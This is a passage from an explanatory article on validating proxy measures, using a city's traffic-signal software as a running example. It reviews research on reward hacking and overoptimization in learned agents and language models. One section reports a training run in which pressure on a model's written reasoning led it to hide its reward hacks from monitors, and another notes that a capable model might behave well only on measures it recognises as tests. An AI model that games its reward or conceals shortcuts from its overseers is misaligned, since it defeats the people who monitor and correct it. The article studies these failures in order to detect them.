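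| Quarters of data used | Early effect on employment, in points | Surrogate index estimate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Anyone who assumed the effect of the first six quarters would last would have overestimated the long-term effect by more than 80%. The index's estimate was nearly right with six quarters of data, but far too low with only one.

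Because the full data existed, the researchers could test the assumptions. Surrogacy clearly failed with one to three quarters of data and passed with six. Comparability failed at six quarters, but the estimate was still good. A constant difference between counties adds the same amount to the treated and control groups, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A difference that varied with the early measurements would not cancel and could have biased the estimate.

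The estimate depended mostly on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. The index's standard error was 0.6 points, half that of the nine-year experiment, but it doesn't account for the risk that an assumption is wrong.

Job training is also a favourable case because the early measurements are part of the outcome. The first six quarters contributed about 2 of the 6.4 points (11.7 × 6/36 = 1.95). Conflicts are not part of a death count, so an index for fatal crashes would depend much more on surrogacy. Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several experiments. A city could contribute by recording conflicts of each type whenever it changes its signals, then adding the injury counts years later.

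### Learning a proxy from past experiments

Observational data, collected without an experiment, can give an index the wrong weights. People with more free time use an online service more both this week and next year, but that doesn't mean pushing someone to use it more this week will keep them for a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 21-month experiment in which the music service Pandora varied the number of advertisements. Methods that used only observational data often misjudged the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

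Large online platforms can instead learn from their own experiments, and some platforms run tens of thousands a year. In each experiment, the platform gives a random group of users a new version of the service and compares them with the rest. An analyst can plot every past experiment's effect on a short-term measurement against its effect on a long-term one, as Buyse and colleagues did with trials, and look for the short-term measurement that best predicts the long-term effect.

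The plot can be badly misleading if the effects are small, because both measurements come from the same users. Suppose a new version does nothing, but its users happen to be slightly more enthusiastic than the control group. Their short-term and long-term measurements will then both be a little higher. Across many experiments, these coincidences form a line on the plot, which looks like evidence that the proxy works. Sigerson and colleagues suggest checking for this by reshuffling which users count as treated. This removes any real effect, so any relationship that remains comes from shared noise.

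Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, found that for many proxies in Google data, the noise had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term outcome. They illustrate the danger with simulated experiments in which the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, the noise has a correlation of 0.7, and the noise has twice the variance of the true effects. The correlation in the measured effects is then

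(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / (1 + 2) = 0.53

A weak proxy therefore looks like a fairly good one. With ten times as many users in each experiment, the noise variance would fall to a tenth of its current value, and the measured correlation would fall to 0.28. Running more experiments of the same size would not help, because it would only estimate the inflated correlation more precisely.

An analyst who can't run larger experiments can estimate the noise within each one and subtract it, as Tripuraneni and colleagues do. The analyst can also split each experiment's users at random and estimate the proxy's effect from one half and the long-term effect from the other, so that the chance errors in the two estimates are independent. Noise in the proxy will still make the relationship between the two effects look weaker than it is, and that needs a separate correction.

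After removing the shared noise, Tripuraneni and colleagues combined three short-term measurements into one proxy and tested it on 307 experiments, holding some out each time. The proxy gave more weight to steadier measurements in small experiments, and to noisier measurements that were closer to the long-term outcome in large ones. It did better than each measurement alone and an earlier method of combining them, but its estimated correlation with the true long-term effect was only 0.30. Under their model, a proxy with that correlation has the right sign about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the errors would be in experiments whose true effect was close to zero, where a wrong sign does little harm.

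The city would have the same problem with its 30 past retimings. If it measured conflicts and injuries at the same junctions in the same months, bad weather or a nearby road closure could affect both and make conflicts look like a better proxy than they are. To weight its proxies, the city would also need at least as many past retimings as proxies, and in practice many more.

### Why online platforms report few reversals

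Sigerson and colleagues summarise a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most of the experts did not think changes commonly help in the short term and harm in the long term, or the reverse. Sigerson and colleagues also cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft researchers reported finding no experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

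The platforms' proxies differ from the medical ones, which can explain the apparent conflict with the medical record. Platforms often use an early reading of the outcome itself, such as visits in the first week to predict visits over six months. The early reading may be part of the later total, as it was for job training. CAST instead used irregular heartbeats to predict deaths. The experts accepted that early readings work less well for infrequent, one-off events such as travel bookings. Fatal crashes are far less frequent than bookings, so the city has almost no early reading of them and must rely on a different kind of measurement, as the doctors did.

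The wait is also shorter, so comparing two weeks with two months will miss harm that takes a year to develop. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality checks on content, including clickbait. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. The experts named content quality changes, aggressive charging in games and some pricing experiments as three areas where reversals are more common. In the clickbait and gaming cases, a change raises the proxy by using up something the proxy doesn't measure, such as users' trust. This is close to VanderWeele's first route.

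Selection biases the evidence from both platforms and medicine. Platforms usually stop experiments that look bad early on, so they rarely learn whether an early loss would have become a gain. Long experiments tend to test changes that somebody already thought important. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Medicine has the opposite bias, because drugs that kill people get more attention than proxies that work as expected. CAST shows that a trusted proxy can be disastrously wrong, but not how often this happens.

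A low rate of reversals would reassure the city only if its software resembled the changes that produced the rate. The experts generally agreed that an index works only for experiments of the same class. For example, an index learned from changes to notifications could mislead about changes to ranking. They also concluded that even a few long experiments are very valuable for checking a proxy, which gives the city a reason to keep some randomly chosen junctions on the old timings for several years.

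### An AI system judged on interval cancers

The MASAI mammography trial shows how much a large randomised trial of an AI system can establish with a good proxy. Its AI system sent only the highest-risk mammograms to a second radiologist, while in the control arm two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

In early results, the AI arm of a mammography screening trial needed 44% fewer readings and found more cancers (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancers Detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence Trial*). But finding more cancers is a weak proxy for saving lives, because some cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The researchers therefore judged the system mainly on interval cancers, which are found between screenings, because these often grow fast and a better reading would have caught some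 of them.

| | AI arm (about 53,000 women) | Control arm (about 53,000 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

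The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI arm no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. The trial met this standard, with an upper confidence limit of 1.18, and radiologists had far less work. A short-staffed screening service therefore has a good reason to consider the system.

Showing that AI reduces interval cancers would take a much larger trial. If the true reduction were 12%, the central estimate, the trial would need around 920,000 women in total, with about 810 interval cancers in the control arm, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The lower number of aggressive cancers is encouraging because these cancers are more likely to kill, but it is one of several secondary comparisons and is based on a difference of 16 cases.

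Some of the rise in sensitivity may also come from detecting harmless cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI arm, but that arm had only 11 fewer interval cancers, which leaves 65 extra. Screening will probably find some of these in the control arm at the next round, and catching them earlier may help. Others may never have caused any trouble. If all 65 were harmless, leaving them out would lower the AI arm's sensitivity from 80.5% to 76.9%, removing about half of its advantage. The next round should help to separate the two kinds, since the control arm's total will catch up only if most of the extra cancers were going to be found anyway.

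To estimate the effect on deaths, researchers would also need to know how much a given drop in interval cancers reduces deaths from breast cancer, preferably from several earlier changes to screening, and whether AI prevents the same kinds of interval cancer as those changes did. Suppose that one in five women with an interval cancer dies of it within ten years, and that catching the cancer at screening would halve her risk. Eleven fewer interval cancers among 53,000 women would then mean about one fewer death. MASAI could not detect a benefit or harm of that size, however long it ran.

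## Testing whether the proxy holds up under optimization

A proxy that tracked crashes across junctions and past retimings can still fail once software trains on it, because the software can find plans unlike any past retiming. A validator therefore has to check the proxy during optimization.

### Why a search finds the proxy's errors

Suppose the city gives each timing plan a safety score in points. The plans' true benefits have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The score equals the true benefit plus an independent error, which also has a standard deviation of 5 points. Across ordinary plans, the score and the benefit have a correlation of 0.71, which would satisfy most validators.

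The plan with the best score is likely to have both a high benefit and a lucky error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for normally distributed benefits and errors, which here becomes

expected true benefit = score × variance of benefit / (variance of benefit + variance of error)

The fraction is one half in this example, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans will score about 23 points and deliver about 11.5. The city would get less benefit than the score predicted but would not be harmed, because a higher score still means a higher benefit on average.

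The true outcome gets worse only if something else goes wrong. Usually, training leads the system to behave in ways for which nobody has checked the proxy. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy learned from answers in which longer ones were always better. A system trained on that proxy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length stops helping.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes such a proxy as a weighted sum of the true quality and a spurious feature. In the city, the spurious feature might be the number of vehicles the cameras lose track of. If that number hardly varies between ordinary plans, the feature adds almost no error and the proxy looks accurate. But software that can change how vehicles queue can raise its score by hiding them behind one another.

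### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Developers often train such models against a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and optimized a language model against each one. They could then measure the gold score at any stage of optimization.

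They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence. To calculate it, take the outputs of the optimized system, work out how many times likelier each one is than it was under the starting system, and average the logarithms. The distance d is the square root of this number. They found different curves for two methods:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, α sets how fast R rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces it. In best-of-n, the system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n.

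The table works out the best-of-n curve for α = 1 and β = 0.2, so that R = d(1 − 0.2d).

| Distance, d | Answers compared, n | Gain if the initial rate had continued | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 147 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 3.0 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 24 million | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 196 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

The slope of the curve is 1 − 0.4d, so the true gain peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. At the peak, the true gain is only half of what it would be if the initial slope had continued. The curve is nearly flat around the peak. Anything from 147 to 22,000 answers gives at least 96% of the maximum gain, so a developer who stops somewhat early loses very little. On the reinforcement learning curve, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance instead of twice.

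The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

Later work confirmed the rise and fall but not the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted those results well, but so did the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. Developers also can't apply a safe distance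 from one method to another, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to make the same progress. They therefore have to measure the curve for their own system.

### Sudden failures in traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations

A smooth curve gives some warning before the true outcome falls, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found cases with almost no warning in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings (traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game). They made the agents more capable by enlarging their networks, training them for longer, or giving them finer control or better observations. More capable agents did worse on the true reward with five of the nine proxies, and the drop was sudden with four of those five.

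In one traffic task, an agent drove a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption, but networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp. Highway traffic then no longer had to slow down for it, so average speed rose even though the people in the stopped car made no progress.

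The proxy reward did not always change when the true reward fell. For example, when the researchers gave traffic agents finer control over acceleration, the true reward declined but the proxy reward stayed about the same. A developer watching only the proxy reward would have missed the decline.

These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that a larger language model did not overoptimize more than a smaller one, though they compared only two sizes. A reward model's errors are also spread over many kinds of answer, which may make the decline gradual, while stopping a car on a ramp is a single trick that an agent either finds or doesn't. Traffic signals seem closer to the ramp case.

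In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) measured how much damage optimizing a proxy can do. They call a proxy good, relative to a starting policy such as ordinary human driving, if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions that policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the starting policy did. This definition suits a validator because it compares the new system with what is already in use.

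The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Values closer to zero are better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with actions kept similar | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, with situations kept similar | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
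| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The traffic, glucose and pandemic proxies all passed the correlation test under the starting policy, but optimizing them made the true penalty larger. The traffic proxy was again average speed, and the penalty became 25 times as large as under the starting policy. The glucose proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health, and the penalty became eight times as large. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and the penalty more than doubled.

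What counts as failure depends on the choice of true outcome. Pan and colleagues reversed the roles in the glucose simulator, using health risk as the proxy and the patient's costs as the true reward. Their larger agents lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall, which is a failure by that true reward, though most hospitals would not call it one.

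### Keeping the optimizer near behaviour that someone has checked

The two middle rows of the table show a partial remedy, a penalty Laidlaw and colleagues added for moving away from the starting policy. Penalizing changes in the agent's actions in each situation barely helped with the pandemic or glucose, because a slightly lower insulin dose, repeated for hours, puts the patient in a quite different state. Penalizing changes in the situations the agent reached worked better, recovering about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose, though only about 20% in the pandemic.

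The researchers tried several penalty strengths and used the true reward to pick the best results, which are the ones reported here. A city that has to wait years for data on fatal crashes can't choose a penalty strength that way. Medians can also hide bad runs. One version of the penalty had a median of −1.34 in traffic, well above the starting policy, but a standard deviation of 22.6 across the five runs.

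Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend the idea. Their method assumes only that the true reward has correlation r with the proxy under the starting policy. It trains the agent against the worst reward that fits this description. Suppose the agent has raised the proxy by p standard deviations. The smallest true gain consistent with the assumption, also in standard deviations, is

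r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

The quantity χ² measures how far the agent has moved from the starting policy. It is 1 if the agent now spends all its time in situations that used to take up half of it, and 3 if they used to take up a quarter. If a proxy with a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward has risen by one standard deviation, then the true reward must have risen by at least 0.8 standard deviations when χ² is 1. When χ² is 3, the guaranteed minimum change in the true reward is just below zero. With a correlation of 0.3 and the same χ² of 3, that minimum is about −1.05 standard deviations, so the same rise in the proxy could accompany serious harm.

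In five test environments, including traffic, pandemic policy and glucose, the method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. This is partly expected, since it trains on the worst case. On the true rewards, it was competitive with the older method but not clearly better. Liu and colleagues also found that the older method had estimated χ² poorly, which let agents drift into situations the starting policy never reached. When they trained the estimator for longer, agents spent much less time in those situations.

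The guarantee doesn't cover those new situations, since a correlation measured under the starting policy gives no information about them. It also requires a value for r. Liu and colleagues write that there is no principled way to choose one, and they chose values by search, from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. For the city, r would be the correlation between conflicts and fatal harm across encounters, and two deaths a year are far too few to estimate it. The city can still use the formula to calculate how high r would have to be before it could trust a given change.

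### When a few errors are enormous

In the city's safety score example, the errors were normally distributed, so very large ones were practically impossible. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often. Suppose 1 timing plan in 1,000 causes camera errors that inflate its score by 100 to 10,000 points, and that these plans have no true benefit on average.

| Plans tried | Chance of including a faulty plan | Benefit of the chosen plan, no faulty plans | Benefit of the chosen plan, 1 in 1,000 faulty |
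|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 10% | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 11.5 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 13.6 | 0 |

A longer search always helps when errors are ordinary, but if a few are enormous, the benefit peaks and then disappears because the plan that wins a long search is almost certain to be faulty. If the city checked 100 random plans against injury records before the search, it would have a 90% chance of finding no faulty ones.

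In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this for systems trained with a KL penalty. If the proxy's error is light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies reach any level of true value, but if it is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward and are no better than the starting system. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that the errors in future rewards may be heavy-tailed, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

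Rare outcomes make heavy-tailed error more likely and harder to notice. Nearly all encounters at a junction end harmlessly, and a handful account for all the harm. A proxy can be almost exactly right about the harmless encounters and off by one death on a harmful one. If injuries were frequent, the city would discover within days that its chosen plan did nothing, but fatal crashes are so rare that it could keep a faulty plan for years.

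A KL penalty also gives little protection against rare harm. Suppose the original signals did something dangerous in one decision out of a million, and the trained ones do it in one out of a thousand. Dangerous decisions are now 1,000 times as frequent, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.006, or d = 0.08, which is barely past the start of the overoptimization curve. The same change gives a χ² of about 1, which is one reason to prefer χ², as Laidlaw and colleagues do. If a validator already knows which actions are dangerous, counting them directly is better still.

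### Signal controllers trained to be safe

Traffic signals offer a direct example of training on the wrong score. *SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) trained signal controllers in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, on an invented junction and a copy of a real one in Cologne. Rules from American signal-timing guidance determined when it was unsafe to let drivers turn left through gaps in oncoming traffic. One version replaces any action that breaks a rule, and another builds the rules into the reward. The table gives averages over ten runs at the invented junction.

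| Controller | Average delay | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 27.38 | 7.0 |
| Trained on traffic flow alone | 10.66 | 24.5 |
| Earlier method, flow and safety in one reward | 20.02 | 0.8 |
| Earlier method, separate estimates for flow and safety | 25.47 | 7.3 |
| SafeLight, rules override actions | 16.57 | 0.2 |
| SafeLight, rules in the reward | 16.60 | 0.0 |

The controller trained on flow alone cut delay by 61% but had three and a half times as many collisions as fixed timings did. Adding the rules removed nearly all the collisions and kept much of the time saved. The two SafeLight versions are too close to rank, because zero collisions in ten runs is compatible with an average of up to 0.3 per run.

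Du and colleagues trained the controllers on waiting times and rules, then counted collisions. Because collisions were not part of the reward, the result is more convincing than a fall in the trained score would be. They also found what the rules had missed. Some collisions happened around the yellow light, when a turning car had entered on green and an oncoming car followed on yellow.

But every collision was simulated. SUMO's drivers rarely crash, so the researchers made them more likely to ignore vehicles already in the junction. The collision counts depend on that setting, and nobody compared them with crashes at the junction in Cologne. According to Du and colleagues, the earlier method with separate estimates needs real crash records, but it uses them to build its measure of risk, not to test the finished controller. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic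 Control*, the 2025 study with the large fall in conflicts, also stayed in simulation. These studies therefore provide evidence that controllers can learn to avoid simulated collisions and conflicts, but nobody has yet tested whether fewer people would be hurt at a real junction.

### Training that hid the shortcuts

Optimization can also spoil a measure used for monitoring. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly). If training also scores the reasoning, the model may learn to leave those signs out.

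Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training acted directly on the written reasoning. Over the course of training, the model used hacking-related terms 61% less often, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

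Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that hacks had fallen by more than half. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the telltale features, the openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%, while the silent ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. Pressure on the reasoning is therefore the likely cause of the drop in mentions, although the evidence comes from only two runs.

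Examining the solutions as well as the reasoning exposed the problem. The city likewise needs some safety measures that are not part of the software's score.

### A test in steps

The city can turn these findings into a procedure:

1. **Divide the measures before training starts.** The software trains on total conflicts and delay. The city holds out crossing conflicts, pedestrians who cross against the signal, and hard braking recorded by phones. Held-out measures should come from different sensors where possible and cover different kinds of crash.
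2. **Write down what should happen.** Past retimings show how far each held-out measure usually moves when conflicts fall by a given amount. The city records that range in advance.
3. **Raise the pressure in large steps.** The software searches 10 plans, then 100, 1,000 and 10,000, because gains depend on the logarithm of the number tried. The city repeats each step several times, and also tries larger networks and finer control over the timings.
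4. **Measure everything again under the new plans.** This includes the link between conflicts and injuries.
5. **Stop when the measures part.** The city keeps the last plan for which every held-out measure stayed within its expected range.

The results might look like this, with the final row taken from the earlier example in which injuries rose.

| Plans tried | Total conflicts (trained) | Crossing conflicts (held out) | Pedestrians crossing on red (held out) | Expected injury crashes |
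|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −8% | −5% | 0% | −6% |
| 100 | −15% | −8% | +1% | −10% |
| 1,000 | −21% | −7% | +6% | −12% |
| 10,000 | −27% | +30% | +15% | +10% |

The trained score improves at every step. At 1,000 plans, however, crossing conflicts have stopped improving and more pedestrians are crossing on red, so the city goes back to the plan from the second step. This makes the estimated reduction in injuries, which covers only vehicles, two percentage points smaller. One step past 1,000 plans would have turned a 12% fall in estimated injuries into a 10% rise. Stopping early makes sense because an overoptimization curve is often flat at the top and can then drop suddenly.

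In the fourth step, the city should not rely on correlation alone. The proxy and the outcome can still have their bad days together even if the outcome has become worse on every day. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward early in training and again at the agent's best proxy score. It usually fell but stayed clearly positive, even where the agent was hacking the reward.

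The level of the outcome is more informative, and the city can test it sooner by comparing it with the proxy's prediction than with the old level. In the earlier example, the conflict total predicted 292 injury crashes a year under the software's plan, but the true figure was 441. It would take about 19 months to show that 441 is worse than the old 400, but only about five weeks to show that it is worse than the predicted 292, or six months if the city tries the plan at 40 of its 200 junctions. These estimates assume that the city knows the expected rate precisely. For fatal crashes, even the fastest of these tests would take about 19 years.

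When the link has changed, developers can refit the proxy to the new behaviour and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total distance among k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final true reward. Refitting works well for language models because people can judge new answers within days, but the city would have to wait months for new injury records each time.

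Automatic detectors are a weaker substitute. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a new agent's actions with those of a trusted one. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one, where guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task.

Held-out measures become less useful as developers use them. Using one to choose among four steps does little damage, but if the developers retrain whenever it looks bad, or compare hundreds of versions on it, they are optimizing it too. The city should therefore keep at least one measure that nobody looks at until the final plan is ready.

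The procedure also can't detect an error that the trained and held-out measures share. If they all come from the same cameras, a plan that hides cyclists from the cameras improves all of them. Gao and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own experiment, since reward models may resemble one another in ways that human judgements do not. They also warn that their curves might no longer hold once models can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which they considered the models of 2022 too weak to do. A signal controller is unlikely to do this, but a capable language model might behave well on any measure it can recognise as a test.

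Some failures appear only after the last step. The developers may later install a larger network and cross a threshold like the one in the merging task. Drivers may take a year to learn that a long green wave rewards speeding. A month at all 200 junctions yields about 10,000 conflicts, so a dangerous response that occurs in 1 in 20,000 conflicts would have a 61% chance of never appearing in the test.

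## Estimating rare failures in simulation

A simulator can run 20,000 conflicts overnight, as many as the city's junctions produce in two months, and it can make dangerous conditions far more common than they are on the road. But its estimates have sampling error, because the tester runs only some of the possible simulations, and model error, because simulated drivers differ from real ones. The methods that follow mostly reduce sampling error.

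### The cost of plain random simulation

The simplest method is to let every simulated event occur at its natural frequency and count the failures. If a run fails with probability p, then N runs produce about Np failures, and this count typically varies by √(Np). The standard error is therefore a fraction 1/√(Np) of the estimate. Reducing it to 10% requires about 100 failures, or about 100/p runs.

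The city's 200 junctions have 2 fatal crashes a year, or one per 876,000 hours at a single junction. Estimating that rate to within 10% would take about 88 million simulated hours. If the simulator ran 100 times faster than real time, 1,000 processors would finish in about five weeks. The city could run that many hours for one final timing plan, but not for each of the thousands its software tries.

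### Making rare events common

Importance sampling reduces the cost by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and giving each failure a smaller weight. The estimate is

estimated p = (1/N) × sum over all runs of [I(x) × f(x)/g(x)]

Here x is everything that happens by chance in a run, f(x) is its natural probability, and g(x) is the probability that the tester samples it. I(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. If the tester makes a combination of events 1,000 times as likely, each failure from that combination counts as a thousandth of a failure.

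Suppose one kind of crash needs two independent coincidences in the same signal cycle: a driver runs a red light, and a driver on the crossing road enters without looking. Each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the crash has a probability of 1 in a million, and plain simulation would take 100 million runs. The tester instead gives each coincidence a probability of one half. A quarter of the runs then crash, and each crash has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 1 in 250,000. With 300 runs and about 75 crashes, the estimate is

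75 × (1/250,000) / 300 = 1 in a million

The standard error is 10%, the same as 100 million plain runs would give.

A bad choice of g can hide failures. Suppose the junction has another kind of crash, in which a pedestrian steps out against the signal in front of a driver who is looking at a phone. Its probability is 4 in a million, so the true total is 5 in a million. If the tester didn't think of this crash and left its causes at their natural frequencies, 300 runs would have about a 1 in 800 chance of including it. The tester would almost always report 1 in a million, with a standard error of 10%, and couldn't tell from the results that the true probability was five times as large.

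The method is still correct on average, because one pedestrian crash in a rare test could raise the estimate to 1 in 75. Reijsbergen, in a thesis on highly reliable systems, warns that an unsuitable sampling distribution can even give the estimate infinite variance. If g makes a failure impossible, that failure will never appear, however many runs are done.

A tester can guard against this by also running some simulations at natural frequencies. By the rule of three, 600,000 such runs without an unexpected kind of crash would show that the unexpected kinds have a combined probability below about 5 in a million. The example used only 300 runs, which means that much of importance sampling's saving in runs depends on already knowing where the failures are.

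### Searching for failures

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the total probability of failure. The first two can help developers fix a system, but only the third gives a rate that a validator can compare with a benchmark.

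Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. It treats the test as a game in which a second optimizer tries to make the system fail:

1. The tester lists the disturbances that the second optimizer may control, such as sensor noise or the movements of other drivers, and gives each a natural probability.
2. At each step of the simulation, the optimizer chooses a disturbance and the system responds.
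3. The optimizer earns a reward for causing a failure. If there is no failure, it loses points according to how far away one was, often measured by the closest distance between two vehicles.
4. It also loses points for each unlikely disturbance, so it prefers a crash that needs four 1-in-10 errors to one that needs a single 1-in-a-million event.
5. It repeats the game many times, using reinforcement learning or a tree search that spends more runs on the most promising choices.

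The number of failures the search finds is a poor guide to how often they occur, because the search is designed to cause them. Even the most likely failure can be much less probable than failure overall. For example, one path to a crash might have a probability of 1 in 100 million, while 10,000 less likely paths, at 1 in 10 billion each, add up to 1 in a million.

### Estimating the total probability

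Subset simulation, which is closely related to what Corso and colleagues call multilevel splitting, does estimate the total. It breaks one rare event into a series of fairly common ones:

P(crash) = P(close) × P(closer, given close) × … × P(crash, given very close)

For the city, a tester could start with 1,000 random runs, rank them by their shortest time to collision (TTC), and keep the most dangerous 100. The least dangerous of those sets the cut-off. The tester then copies the 100 runs until there are 1,000 again and makes small random changes to each copy. The rule for accepting changes preserves the natural frequencies of runs but rejects any run less dangerous than the cut-off. The most dangerous 100 of the new batch set the next cut-off, and so on until the cut-off is an actual crash. A crash with a probability of 1 in a million takes six batches, or about 6,000 runs, because each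 batch keeps a tenth of its runs and 0.1⁶ is a millionth.

The standard error of subset simulation would be about 23% if the runs in each batch were independent, but it is larger in practice because copies resemble one another. Plain simulation would need about 19 million runs to reach 23%. Subset simulation produces simulated crashes, while the extreme-value method extrapolates to them. Both methods work poorly for failures that no near miss leads to. In subset simulation, this is because an early batch could discard the conditions that cause those failures.

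Corso and colleagues also describe a method suited to learned systems, which uses earlier versions of a system to find where it is likely to fail. A half-trained controller fails more often than the finished one, and often in related ways. A tester can train a model on those failures, then use it to choose which conditions to sample for the finished controller. Weighting the sampled results still corrects for this selection, but the method could miss a failure that appeared only late in training.

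Long simulations are harder, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of all its random choices. If a run has 100 choices and each weight varies by about 20%, the products vary so much that the effective sample size is only about a fiftieth of the number of runs. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) notes that existing methods do not scale to long tasks with many possible states. Its method adapts the sampling to the current situation, so it can leave most choices alone and change only those that matter.

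### Teaching simulated drivers when to be dangerous

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied this idea to driverless cars. They trained the vehicles around the tested car to drive normally almost all the time, but to make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments with a known probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the preliminary task of causing as many crashes as possible, because nearly all its training data came from moments when nothing could go wrong. The researchers therefore removed those moments, which made up 99.3% of the time steps, and joined the critical ones together. The network then learned to cause crashes.

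The surrounding vehicles also had to make the crash-rate estimate as precise as possible, so Feng and colleagues based the reward on the estimate's variance. When the vehicles learned from data they had generated themselves, crashes became more common during training, but the final estimate was too low. The researchers avoided this error by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed way of driving.

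In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. Plain simulation needed 190 million runs to reach the chosen precision, and the new method needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. These figures exclude the simulation needed to train the surrounding vehicles. However, the same vehicles worked for a different driving system without retraining, so a developer could train them once and reuse them in many tests.

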